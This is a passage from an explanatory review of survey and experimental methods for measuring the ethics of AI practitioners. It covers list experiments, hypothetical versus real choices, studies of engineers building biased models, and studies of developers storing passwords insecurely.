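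Any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from the sensitive statement. If the short list averages 2.10 true statements and the long list 2.45, the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 35% of respondents (2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35). *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this estimate assumes the extra statement doesn't change people's answers to the others and that they report their totals truthfully. The harmless statements should be chosen so that they are rarely all true of the same person, because anyone who reports the maximum on the long list reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them.

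List experiments lose far more precision than randomised response because the harmless statements add variation unrelated to misconduct. The next table assumes a true rate of 35%, honest answers, and totals with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Standard error with 400 people | 95% interval | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.4 points | 30–40% | 400 |
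| Randomised response | 3.7 points | 28–42% | about 950 |
| List experiment | 10 points | 15–55% | about 7,000 |

*When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and precision. With 400 people, a list experiment is typically closer to the truth than a direct question only if lying would distort the direct answers by about 10 points or more. A double-list design, described in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Experimental Survey Studies* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler), can recover some precision. Each group sees the long version of one list and the short version of the other, and the researchers average the two estimates. If people's answers to the two lists are unrelated, the standard error in the example falls from 10 points to about 7.

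List experiments can produce very different results from direct questions. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one to estimate how many Vietnamese undergraduates cheated with AI chatbots, and the estimated rate was almost three times the rate that students admitted when asked directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, combined 303 estimates from 89 articles and found that list experiments performed better than direct questions on average, but the results varied widely. All the studies also relied on the assumption that made the crosswise model look better than it was.

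Nobody seems to have used randomised response or a list experiment with AI practitioners. Jerke, Johann and colleagues, in *Handle with care*, tried indirect formats on academic researchers, a related group. *Hidden Topics* applies list experiments to AI models, which can answer as often as the researcher likes, so sample size is hardly a problem there, but it would be a serious problem with developers. With 105 professionals, the number in the experiment on the ACM's code, a simple list experiment would have a margin of error of about 38 percentage points in either direction.

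### Missing context and missing options

Even developers who answer honestly can give misleading answers, because they have to fill in details the scenario leaves out. One may assume that a biased hiring tool only suggests candidates to a recruiter, while another assumes it rejects them automatically. These assumptions could lead them to choose different answers even if they agree about ethics.

Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, warn that scenarios work poorly when they can't reproduce the pressures of the real situation. They recommend giving respondents enough background, particularly if each person reads only one version and has nothing to compare it with. They also recommend asking people like the intended respondents which details are realistic, and choosing situations that respondents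 know, because answers may otherwise be artificial. The AI Ethics Quiz has trouble meeting the last recommendation because most of the practitioners who took it had never developed AI.

A more lifelike format may help too. Aguinis and Bradley recommend media such as video, partly because it includes distractions that a written paragraph lacks, but fewer than 6% of the studies they reviewed used it. Cost is one obstacle, as one study they mention had to hire five professional actors. For developers, a cheaper version might be a test report, a list of open tasks and a few messages from a manager, with the ethical problem somewhere among them.

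Missing options are easier to fix. In a pilot, researchers can let respondents write in their own action, then turn common responses into options. For the Waymo item, "ask for a later deadline" would probably be one of them. Researchers can also ask what else respondents would want to know before deciding. If half of the respondents ask whether the data are encrypted, that detail should be added to the scenario.

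### Order and number of questions

Earlier questions can influence later answers. A developer who has just read about a fatal software failure may judge the next shortcut more harshly, and one who has refused four requests in a row may refuse a fifth to be consistent.

In the study by Randall and Fernandes, students first reported whether they had done each of the ten unethical things and later rated how desirable those things were. Someone who had just admitted to copying answers had a reason to rate copying as less bad. This could have inflated the correlation of 0.68, but the study can't show by how much because everyone answered in the same order.

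Showing scenarios in random order spreads such effects evenly over the items but doesn't remove them. Researchers can check for them by analysing only each person's answer to the first scenario they saw, but this requires many people. With 11 scenarios and 105 professionals, only nine or ten people would see any given scenario first.

Using fewer questions reduces these effects but makes scores less reliable, meaning that they reflect stable differences between people less and chance more. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability depends on the number of similar questions, k:

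reliability of k questions = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single question. The ten questions about misconduct had an internal consistency of 0.65, which implies that r is about 0.16. If questions about AI ethics have a similar r, a score based on three of them, the number the AI Ethics Quiz uses for some principles, would have a reliability of only 0.36. Reaching 0.80 would take about 22 questions.

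Low reliability also makes a test look worse at predicting behaviour than it is. If researchers measure the behaviour without error, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.36, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30.

Adding questions helps only if they measure the same thing. Randall and Fernandes found that dropping any one of their ten questions did not raise internal consistency, and they concluded that students distinguish between different kinds of misconduct. Developers may too. Someone who is careful with users' data might readily copy code from a former employer, and a single ethics score would hide this difference.

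Aguinis and Bradley repeat an older warning that too many scenarios can cause "information overload and fatigue", while too few can bias responses towards the issues they contain. For studies that estimate the weight of each feature, they recommend at least five scenarios per feature, plus four or five repeated scenarios. The repeats show how consistently a person answers. If a developer rates the same scenario 20 on one occasion and 70 on another, a 10-point difference between her ratings of two versions is weak evidence that she judges them differently.

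### Ethics cues and volunteers

An invitation that mentions AI ethics can affect a survey's results by alerting participants to the topic and putting off people who find it tedious. Höglinger and Jann avoided this by advertising their study of cheating as a survey on "Mood and Personality".

A survey can mislead when people who care about its topic are more likely to answer it. Suppose half of all developers care strongly about ethics, and 90% of them would object to releasing a biased model, compared with 50% of the rest. The true share who would object is 70%. If 30% of those who care answer the survey but only 10% of the others do, three quarters of the respondents will care strongly, and the survey result will be about 80%. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this overestimate.

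Random assignment doesn't solve this, because every group still consists of volunteers. The share of volunteers who would build cheat software, for example, may differ from the share of all developers who would.

Researchers could measure the effect of the cue separately from that of self-selection. They would invite everyone to a survey about decisions in software projects, then tell a random half of the respondents that it concerns ethics. Any difference between the two halves' answers beyond chance would come from the cue. To measure self-selection, researchers would instead vary whether the invitation mentions ethics, then tell all respondents about the ethical theme once they had agreed to take part.

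The surest way to avoid self-selection is to get nearly everyone in a defined group to answer, such as all the developers in one department. The 1990 review of business ethics research found that most studies had low response rates and surveyed whoever was easy to reach. An employer can raise the response rate by setting aside work time for the survey, but this gives developers a new reason to worry about who will see their answers.

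## Hypothetical and real choices compared

A developer can answer a well-written scenario honestly and in private and still be wrong about what she would do, partly because her answer has no consequences. Researchers call the resulting difference between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. To measure it, they have to present the same choice both as a hypothetical and as a real decision.

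None of the studies described here studied AI practitioners. Their participants were mostly students, research volunteers, employers and voters, who made decisions about matters such as electric shocks, job applicants and citizenship. Applying the results to software work therefore requires an argument about which of these situations resemble those that practitioners face.

### Three kinds of match

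Practitioners' answers to a hypothetical scenario can match their real behaviour in one respect but not in another. Suppose 200 developers answer a scenario about releasing a biased model and later face the same decision at work. In both the scenario and the real decision, a manager orders the same randomly chosen half of them to release the model.

| | Say they would release it | Release it |
|---|---|---|
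| No order (100 developers) | 10 | 50 |
| Order (100 developers) | 30 | 70 |

Overall, 20% of developers say they would release the model, but 60% do. The order changes the rate by 20 percentage points in both columns, so a questionnaire would correctly measure the effect of orders even though it greatly overestimates how many developers refuse.

The table doesn't show whether a developer's answer predicts her own behaviour. Of the 100 developers who received no order, 10 said they would release the model. If 5 of them do so, along with 45 of the other 90, both groups release it half the time and the answers predict nothing. If all 10 release it, along with 40 of the other 90, the rates are 100% and 44%, so saying they would release it is quite informative. The total is 50 in both cases. Overall rates can even match exactly when the answers don't predict what individuals do, for instance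 if 50 developers say they would release the model and 50 do, but only 25 people are in both groups.

The kind of match needed between hypothetical and real choices depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know how many developers would refuse an illegal request needs the refusal rates to match. An employer who uses a scenario test to choose between two candidates needs each candidate's answers to predict what that candidate would do.

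### How far the overall rates differ

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock that another person was about to receive, and paying the full £1 prevented it. The volunteer then watched a video of the other person's hand as the shock arrived. At the end, volunteers could multiply the money they had kept by a random number up to ten. The other person was an accomplice and the videos were pre-recorded. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

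People kept an average of £1.53 in the hypothetical scenario and £12.52 in the real experiment, where all 20 participants kept some money. Yet 74% of the 88 people in a separate survey predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

However, the two groups faced slightly different choices. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and standard deviation exactly match a result in which 24 of the 26 people gave up all their money and two kept it all. In the real version, people could also pay for a weaker shock, and they spent about 37p a round on average. The £11 gap therefore combines the effects of real stakes and of having more options.

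In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three more hypothetical versions. One was a longer text, and another took people through the 20 rounds on a computer with imaginary money and shocks. In the third and most realistic version, 15 people also met the other person and felt a mild sample shock. People kept more money as the versions became more realistic, and the average in the most realistic one was almost the same as with real money.

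The comparison is imprecise because it involves so few people. If the amounts varied about as much in that version as in the real one, the margin of error is about £3.30 either way. Even so, real stakes alone would explain at most about a third of the £11 gap, and the detail and format of the task would explain the rest. This is encouraging for questionnaire writers, who can add detail and change the format but can't easily add real stakes.

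The gap can be even larger when an authority makes an unethical request. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012), an experimenter asked 149 participants to write a message encouraging fellow students to join a distressing experiment. Of these, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter to a higher authority. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they themselves would do, only 4% predicted they would obey.

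The people making predictions had an easier task in one respect, because being asked whether they would go along with the request made it fairly obvious that something was wrong. The participants met the request in the middle of a writing task. But a difference of 73 percentage points is too large for such predictions to be even a rough guide to how many people will obey.

People don't always behave worse than they say they would. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which diverting a runaway trolley towards one person would save five others. They showed 192 students two cages and told them that the five mice in one would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds. A student could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned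 this only afterwards.

Among these students, 16% let the timer run out, while 34% of 83 others who only read a description said they would do so. Someone who wants to minimise suffering will probably think the students facing real mice behaved better, but someone who thinks it is wrong to direct harm at an innocent victim will think they behaved worse.

Many of the students also doubted that the shock in the real choice would be delivered. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. But only 12 had been completely certain, and most reported feeling very uncomfortable, so they seem to have taken the choice seriously.

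Sociologists often cite a hiring study by Pager and Quillian (2005) as evidence against surveys. *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, by Brauer, Day and Hammond, describes the study's design and reanalyses its numbers. Pairs of men with similar credentials applied for entry-level jobs at 350 employers in Milwaukee, and one man in each pair claimed to have a criminal record. The researchers later surveyed the employers about a similar hypothetical applicant, who had served 12 months in prison for a drug offence. Of the employers surveyed, 62% said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him. In the field experiment, employers had called back only 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the Black applicants with one.

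Employers had also called back only 34% of the white applicants without a record and 14% of the Black ones, so the lack of a callback didn't necessarily mean that an employer would refuse to hire someone like the applicant. In the survey, employers considered one applicant on his own, but the real applicant competed with others, including at least one man with similar credentials and no record. The survey therefore measured whether a criminal record would rule him out, while the callbacks measured whether he was among the best applicants. Some of the difference between the survey answers and the callbacks may still be hypothetical bias, but these figures aren't enough to work out how much.

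### Whether the same features matter

A factorial survey can be useful even if it gets the overall rate wrong, as long as it gets the effects of the features right. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications until 2003. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot.

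*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these decisions in a survey of 1,979 Swiss citizens. Each respondent judged invented applicants who varied in seven features, including country of origin, education and language skills. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had been about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands, while a high level of education had lowered the chance of rejection by only about 3 points.

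The researchers tried five formats, and the best one came within 2 points of the real effects on average. In this format, respondents saw two applicants side by side in a table and accepted or rejected each. The match is impressive because the survey took place more than ten years after the last votes and respondents had a reason to hide any prejudice against particular nationalities.

Hainmueller and colleagues tested how applicants' features affected people's choices, not the overall acceptance rate. One of their survey formats made respondents choose between two applicants, which fixes the acceptance rate at 50% whatever people think of immigration. Such a survey can still show which features make an applicant more popular. The researchers couldn't test whether a person's survey answers predicted that person's own vote, because the real ballots were secret.

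A more recent study of hiring had much less success. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to employers in Germany and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a factorial survey. The survey results did not match the employers' real responses well, even when the researchers left out respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort.

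*Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* (2025), Justin Pickett's reply in Sociological Science, objects that the field experiment and the survey were too different to compare. He thinks researchers should ask why such results differ instead of assuming the survey is invalid. Forster and Neugebauer responded by repeating their call for caution.

Pickett is right that a mismatch between survey answers and actual hiring doesn't show that the employers were insincere, as the competition among applicants in Milwaukee illustrates. But if a survey differs from the real decision in ways that change the results, it will predict hiring wrongly even when the answers are sincere.

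### Whether an answer predicts a person's behaviour

Pager and Quillian also compared each employer's survey answer with what that employer had done, and found almost no relationship between the two. The published figures imply that 7 of the 96 employers (7.3%) who said they were likely to hire the applicant had called back the man with a record, compared with 4 of the 60 (6.7%) who said they were unlikely to. Other researchers have used this result to argue that what people say is a poor guide to what they do.

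Eleven callbacks are too few to support that conclusion. Brauer and colleagues calculated that a study of this design would have only a 22% to 66% chance of detecting a strong relationship, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. The 95% interval for the difference in callback rates runs from willing employers calling back about 9 percentage points less often than unwilling ones to 8 points more often. When Brauer and colleagues grouped the answers in other ways, for example by comparing employers who were "very likely" to hire the applicant with all the rest, they found a 76% to 81% probability that the more willing group called back more often, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

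The students in the mouse experiment had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved more of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). Among those who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

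Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) disputed that such dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) wrote that the real-life test had at least a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. This is hard to reconcile with their published figures, which imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio with real mice. That range includes the hypothetical group's odds ratio of 2.14, so the ratings may predict the real choice as well as the hypothetical one.

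The timing also favoured the hypothetical group. Its members rated the dilemmas and answered the question about the mice in one sitting, while the others faced the real mice one to two weeks after their ratings. People's answers tend to be more consistent within a session than across two weeks, whether or not anything is at stake.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) has much better data on individuals. In 2022, members of a Hungarian survey panel read 12 hypothetical requests to donate their social media data to researchers and rated their willingness from 0 to 10. Nine months later, 769 of them received a real request. Like the hypothetical requests, it offered money, but people had to download their data from Google and Facebook, upload the files and complete a long questionnaire.

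The correlation between rated willingness to donate and actual donation was 0.28, similar to the correlation between moral reasoning scores and ethical behaviour. Among people who gave the lowest rating, 7.7% donated their data, compared with 34.7% of those who gave the highest. The ratings were therefore informative, but about two thirds of the people who seemed most willing did not donate.

Whether the hypothetical and real rates matched overall depends on whether the act is defined as consenting or donating. When people were actually asked to donate, 62% consented but only 21% donated, so a study that measured only consent would have made them look far more generous. Nearly a quarter of the sample started the upload but didn't finish it.

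Willingness and donation also had different predictors. People who scored high on the personality trait of openness were much more likely to say they would donate, but no more likely to do it. Education had no significant relationship with willingness, but the predicted donation rate was under 10% for the least educated and over 30% for people with university degrees, perhaps because the upload was technically difficult. A researcher who relied on the survey would have been wrong about which people donate. This doesn't contradict the Swiss result, because Kmetty and Stefkovics compared the effects of people's characteristics, not the effects of changing the request.

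Other studies found closer agreement. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite one by Keusch and colleagues, who asked people for their Facebook data immediately after a survey. About 80% said they were willing and only about a third completed the donation, but fairly similar factors predicted willingness and donation. Drasch (2019) used a factorial survey to ask women returning to work about job offers. Those who were more willing to accept jobs with unattractive features were more likely to have found work a year later, although some factors affected intentions and behaviour differently. The women actually faced this kind of decision, which probably made their answers more realistic.

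### Why stated and enacted choices diverge

The simplest explanation, which Bostyn gave to Medical Xpress (2018), is that people can pick the most socially acceptable option in a hypothetical situation because they "do not have to live with the consequences". This fits the people who gave up imaginary money to protect a stranger, and those who offered to donate data but abandoned the upload. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people in the most realistic hypothetical version of the shock experiment also faced no consequences and still kept about as much as those with real money.

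People may also misjudge themselves, even when they try to answer honestly. In a short scenario, they have to imagine how tempting the money would be or how awkward it would feel to refuse. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people given few details fall back on a moral rule, such as not harming others. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge trolley-style situations because they have never been in one. If so, people should predict their behaviour better in situations they know well, which would help explain Drasch's result.

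Pressure from an authority is especially hard to imagine. In *Dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) write that Stanley Milgram designed his 1960s obedience experiments to study conditions under which most people conform in their behaviour "despite verbally disagreeing". A questionnaire may record only the disagreement. In the 2012 experiment, people who obeyed did not differ significantly in personality or other personal characteristics from those who refused or reported the request. This could mean that the situation mattered more than the person, but with only 13 or 14 people reporting the request, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

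Real choices also often come with less time and more emotion. The students with the mice had 20 seconds to decide. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), a brain-imaging study, found that real and hypothetical moral choices involve different neural mechanisms, but this doesn't show which way people's decisions will shift when the choice is real.

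The mouse experiment shows why the direction is hard to predict. Students who saw live mice were more likely to press the button than those who only read about them. A leading theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that stronger emotions make people less willing to sacrifice one victim to save several. Emotion may have affected the students' choices, but using the theory to correct the hypothetical answers would have made them less accurate.

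### Which software decisions resemble these studies

The Swiss survey worked well partly because the real decision closely resembled a scenario. A voter read a short description of a stranger and made a private choice that required no sacrifice from her. Some software decisions have these features. A member of a review committee may read a one-page summary of a proposed face recognition system and vote on whether the company should build it. A developer may rank a list of feature requests, as the students planning the invented shopping mall did. For decisions like these, a factorial survey could probably estimate fairly well how much people's consent to the use of their data affects the choice.

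Many of the decisions that worry ethicists more closely resemble those in the studies where answers and behaviour diverged. A manager may ask a developer for code that tracks people without their knowledge, and to refuse, she may have to tell him in person and explain herself at her next performance review. Surveys will probably overstate how many developers would refuse. In the experiment on the ACM's code of ethics, for example, more of the professionals would probably have agreed to build the cheat software if a real manager had asked them.

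The obedience experiment isn't a sound basis for estimating how many more, though. Its participants had to respond on the spot to someone they would probably never work with again. An engineer usually has days or weeks to think and can talk to colleagues or a lawyer. She may also fear prosecution if she complies. These differences make refusal easier, but her salary and her relationship with her manager make it harder than for a volunteer who can walk out. Without data from engineers, there is no good way to tell how far these influences offset each other.

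The shock experiment also resembles software work in that its participants made 20 small decisions instead of one large one, as people often do when ethical problems arise at work. A developer may sincerely say that she would never release a biased model, then cut short one fairness check after another because something else is due, without ever making the single choice described in the scenario. Researchers could make the question more realistic by giving her a week's tasks and asking how many hours she would spend on each.

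Checking a model for bias also resembles the data donation, since a developer's good intentions have no effect unless she completes several tedious steps. She may have to obtain demographic data, write the test and persuade someone to delay the release. A survey might find that most developers are willing to run such checks when few would finish one. Making the checks easier could then help more than persuading developers that the checks matter. However, the people who abandoned the upload had also been less willing at the start than those who finished it.

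The bias could occasionally run the other way. Suppose an overloaded medical alert service is about to fail for a large region, and an engineer can shift the failure to a smaller region. On a questionnaire, she may be reluctant to choose who gets hurt. In a real outage, with a minute to decide, she may be more willing to act, as the students were with the mice. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume every survey makes engineers look better than they are.

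Familiarity with the situation should matter too. Most developers have had to decide whether to stay late, so they can answer the Waymo item partly from memory. Few have been asked to write software that cheats a regulator, so their answers to that item depend more on imagination.

Researchers could test whether detail and format change developers' answers as much as they changed the Cambridge volunteers' answers. Some developers would answer a short scenario, while others would spend an hour on a simulated project, making small decisions about what to skip. This would be cheaper than experiments in which engineers write real code.

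## Experiments that record what people build or instruct

Researchers can avoid relying on stated choices by giving people a task and recording what they produce. In the experiments below, engineers built prediction models, developers wrote login code, and members of the public instructed machines to report die rolls for money. It is harder to look ethical by writing code than by ticking "refuse", but bad code is harder to interpret, because the developer may have chosen to ignore a problem, never noticed it, or not known how to fix it.

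### Four hundred engineers predict maths scores

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their models to 20,000 new people. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew how well those people had done on a maths test.

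Most of the engineers were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, with an average of 1.2 years' work experience. Nearly a third had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. The published sample figures don't quite match. The 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people imply 410 engineers, but the researchers describe their 60 freelancers as 20% of the sample, which would mean a sample of 300.

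Chance decided which of four sets of materials an engineer received:

| Training data | Additional material |
|---|---|
| Biased | None (the control group) |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

In Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the study, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, the biased data contain people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. For example, if men and women do equally well in the population but most high-scoring women are missing from the sample, a model trained on that sample will learn that women are worse at maths.

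The student engineers did the task as graded homework, and the freelance engineers were to compete for prizes and bonuses. The researchers randomly varied the students' incentives within each of the four groups, setting a lower or higher accuracy threshold for passing and offering more or less extra credit for beating it.

To test the models for discrimination, Cowgill and colleagues included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If a model predicts 260 points for the man and 245 for the woman, the difference must come from gender. A model can pass this audit and still be unfair, for example if it ignores gender but lowers its predictions for people who spent years at home with children. An accurate model can also fail the audit if men and women with the same background score differently on average. The researchers therefore also needed the candidates' true scores.

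### What made the predictions biased

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The four-page conference summary leaves the effect sizes to a longer manuscript, so its "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%. The share also depends on how badly the researchers skewed the data, just as the weights in a factorial survey depend on the levels researchers choose. With a milder skew, the engineers' own decisions would probably have accounted for a larger share of whatever bias remained.

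About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those who received representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that good data make extra work more worthwhile because each hour improves the model more. Effort can therefore be a misleading sign of conscience, since engineers with poor data worked less than others who were, on average, just like them.

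The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, not bias. The average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a model underestimates women by 10 points on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 30 points. The average squared error for women is 10² + 30² = 1,000. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 25, the average squared error drops to 10² + 25² = 725. An employer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked, even though the model still underestimates women by 10 points on average.

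Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The comparison with the reminder group is more reliable because engineers were randomly assigned to receive the paper. Those who understood it may have been better at statistics and might have built fairer models anyway.

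Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link men and women with careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less bias on the test wrote less biased code. A study of 400 people can usually detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a strong link between test scores and biased code is unlikely. The evidence is weaker for some minorities, because only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

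Gender did affect which errors engineers made. Models built by two men were more likely to make similar errors than models built by a man and a woman, so averaging them helped less. If two models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them leaves (1 + r)/2 of the error variance. That is 90% when r is 0.8, but only 50% when the errors are uncorrelated. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that both models share, so if both underestimate women's scores by 10 points, their average will too.

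This finding is easy to misread as a claim about individual men. VentureBeat misinterpreted the results and had to correct the headline and text of its article about the study. The corrected article explains that engineers of different races and genders were individually about equally biased.

### Lack of skill or lack of concern

Klein (2020) reports in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an account of a talk by Cowgill, that both biased data and "biased programmers" affected the outcome. The phrase "biased programmers" is misleading if it suggests prejudice, because the mechanism Klein then describes is the interaction of data, effort and incentives. An engineer with no view about women can produce a model that underestimates them by fitting a standard model to the data she was given.

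Even the engineers who ignored the technical paper may have cared about bias. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua anticipated in their plan that programmers might fail to understand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. Only ignoring them could reflect a lack of concern, but an engineer might also do that because she doubts that they work or has another assignment due, and the biased model looks much the same whatever the cause.

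The incentives make it harder still to draw conclusions about ethics. The researchers graded the models on a representative population, so an engineer who removed the bias could expect a better grade. Even someone who cared only about her grade had a good reason to treat women fairly, so the task posed no conflict between fairness and self-interest. It tested whether engineers could build an accurate model from flawed data much more than whether they would put fairness first. This may also be why the implicit association test predicted so little, since engineers had little to gain from acting on a prejudice.

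A modified version could measure engineers' priorities. Researchers would first have every engineer correct a practice dataset to find out who can. They would then take some of those who succeeded and grade their work on test data with the same skew as the training data, so that removing the bias lowers the grade. The accuracy an engineer gives up to treat women fairly would be a reasonable measure of how much that engineer values fairness. A few weeks before the experiment, researchers could also give the engineers a scenario about a biased hiring model, then check whether their answers predict how much accuracy they give up.

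### Passwords that nobody asked to protect

Researchers in computer security have made more progress in separating skill from attention. A website that stores users' passwords as plain text exposes all of them if someone steals the database. A careful developer stores a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, and adds random data called a salt so that identical passwords don't produce identical hashes. Storing passwords carelessly is a typical ethical failure in software, because the harm falls on strangers and the product works well without the extra effort.

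In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues asked whether developers write insecure code because they don't think about security or because it is too difficult. In an eight-hour laboratory study at the University of Bonn, 20 computer science students wrote the registration and login code for an invented social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely. The others believed the study was about the usability of programming frameworks, and their instructions did not mention security.

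A follow-up in 2018 brought the total to 40 students. None of the 20 without the instruction stored the passwords securely, though two tried and gave up. Of the 20 with the instruction, 12 achieved some level of security. If the two groups were equally skilled, about 60% of the uninstructed students could have protected the passwords if asked, and the other 40% would have failed anyway through lack of skill or effort. With only 20 people per group, the 60% could plausibly be anything from 36% to 81%.

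Some students in the 2017 study understood security well but didn't apply what they knew, while others who knew very little produced secure code. Every student who succeeded in either study had copied code from somewhere, so the skill they needed was largely finding a good example. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, a 2021 study of developers' reasons for their password code, adds that developers who store passwords insecurely often think they are following best practices. These developers would probably appear conscientious in a questionnaire.

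A simple instruction helped with passwords, whereas the reminder in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment did little to reduce bias. One reason is that the students were explicitly asked to act, while the engineers were only told that bias was possible. The other is that ready-made code for hashing passwords is easy to find, but correcting an unrepresentative sample takes statistical judgement. Prompting works when people can easily find a solution, which suggests a limit to what a code of ethics can do even if it changes people's answers. The ACM's code did not detectably change them.

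### The same task as a paid job

Of the 28 students who didn't produce a secure solution, 15 said that they would have done so for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested how believable this stated choice was. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. The team invented the company and built it a website because a freelancer in a pilot had guessed that the original task was a university exercise.

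The freelancers, too, generally stored passwords securely only when the job description asked for it, and their code was about as good as the students'. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. According to Sophos News (2019), only 15 of the 43 freelancers used salting. These results make the 15 students' explanation much less convincing, because the freelancers believed that real users would depend on their code and still made the same mistakes. They don't prove that the students were wrong about themselves, since the freelancers were different people.

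Storing passwords in Base64 is nearly as dangerous as storing them in plain text, but a developer who does so has noticed that passwords need protection and has tried to provide it. Her mistake reflects a lack of skill rather than concern, so a lecture on responsibility would not help her.

The freelancer study also offers a rare comparison of what the same developers said and did. In a questionnaire after the job, a number of them said they would store passwords securely without being asked, although their own first submissions had been insecure. Naiakshina and colleagues list this under social desirability and warn against relying on developers' own reports about password storage. But some freelancers may have been sincerely describing what they would do from then on, because the "client" had already asked everyone who submitted plain-text passwords to store them securely.

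The team also randomly assigned participants a job offer of €100 or €200. The pay made no detectable difference to security, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because a yes-or-no comparison between two groups of about 21 can reliably detect only gaps of about 43 percentage points or more. Larger samples would be expensive. The team eventually paid everyone €200, plus €20 for the questionnaire, or about €9,400 in total. McNamara and colleagues paid less than half as much for answers from 105 professionals.

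### Noticing problems in a face recognition project

The behavior of the unprompted password groups is close to a measure of ethical sensitivity, but a developer who stored passwords in plain text may have noticed the problem and ignored it. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) had 23 machine learning engineers think aloud while they worked, to try to observe directly whether they noticed ethical problems. The engineers, eight of whom were students, had from about a month to 15 years of experience.

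Boyd told them that a national chain of jewellery shops wanted a system to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They had about 25 minutes to explore 171 photographs of faces and plan what to do next. Boyd had built four ethical problems into the project:

- the privacy of the people in the photographs
- the privacy of people in the shops
- the risk that the system would work worse for some groups, since about 89% of the faces appeared to be white and 71% male
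- the idea of punishing people for looking suspicious before they had done anything

Eleven of the engineers also received a datasheet, a document that describes where a dataset comes from, what it contains and how people should use it. The other 12 had only the photographs and the project description. Boyd recorded when each engineer first mentioned an ethical problem. Boyd then interviewed the engineers, starting with neutral questions about the plan, moving on to its limitations, and asking only at the end whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. This method separates engineers who raise a problem on their own from those who recognise it only when asked. Jantunen and colleagues could not make this distinction because they asked participants "What could go wrong?"

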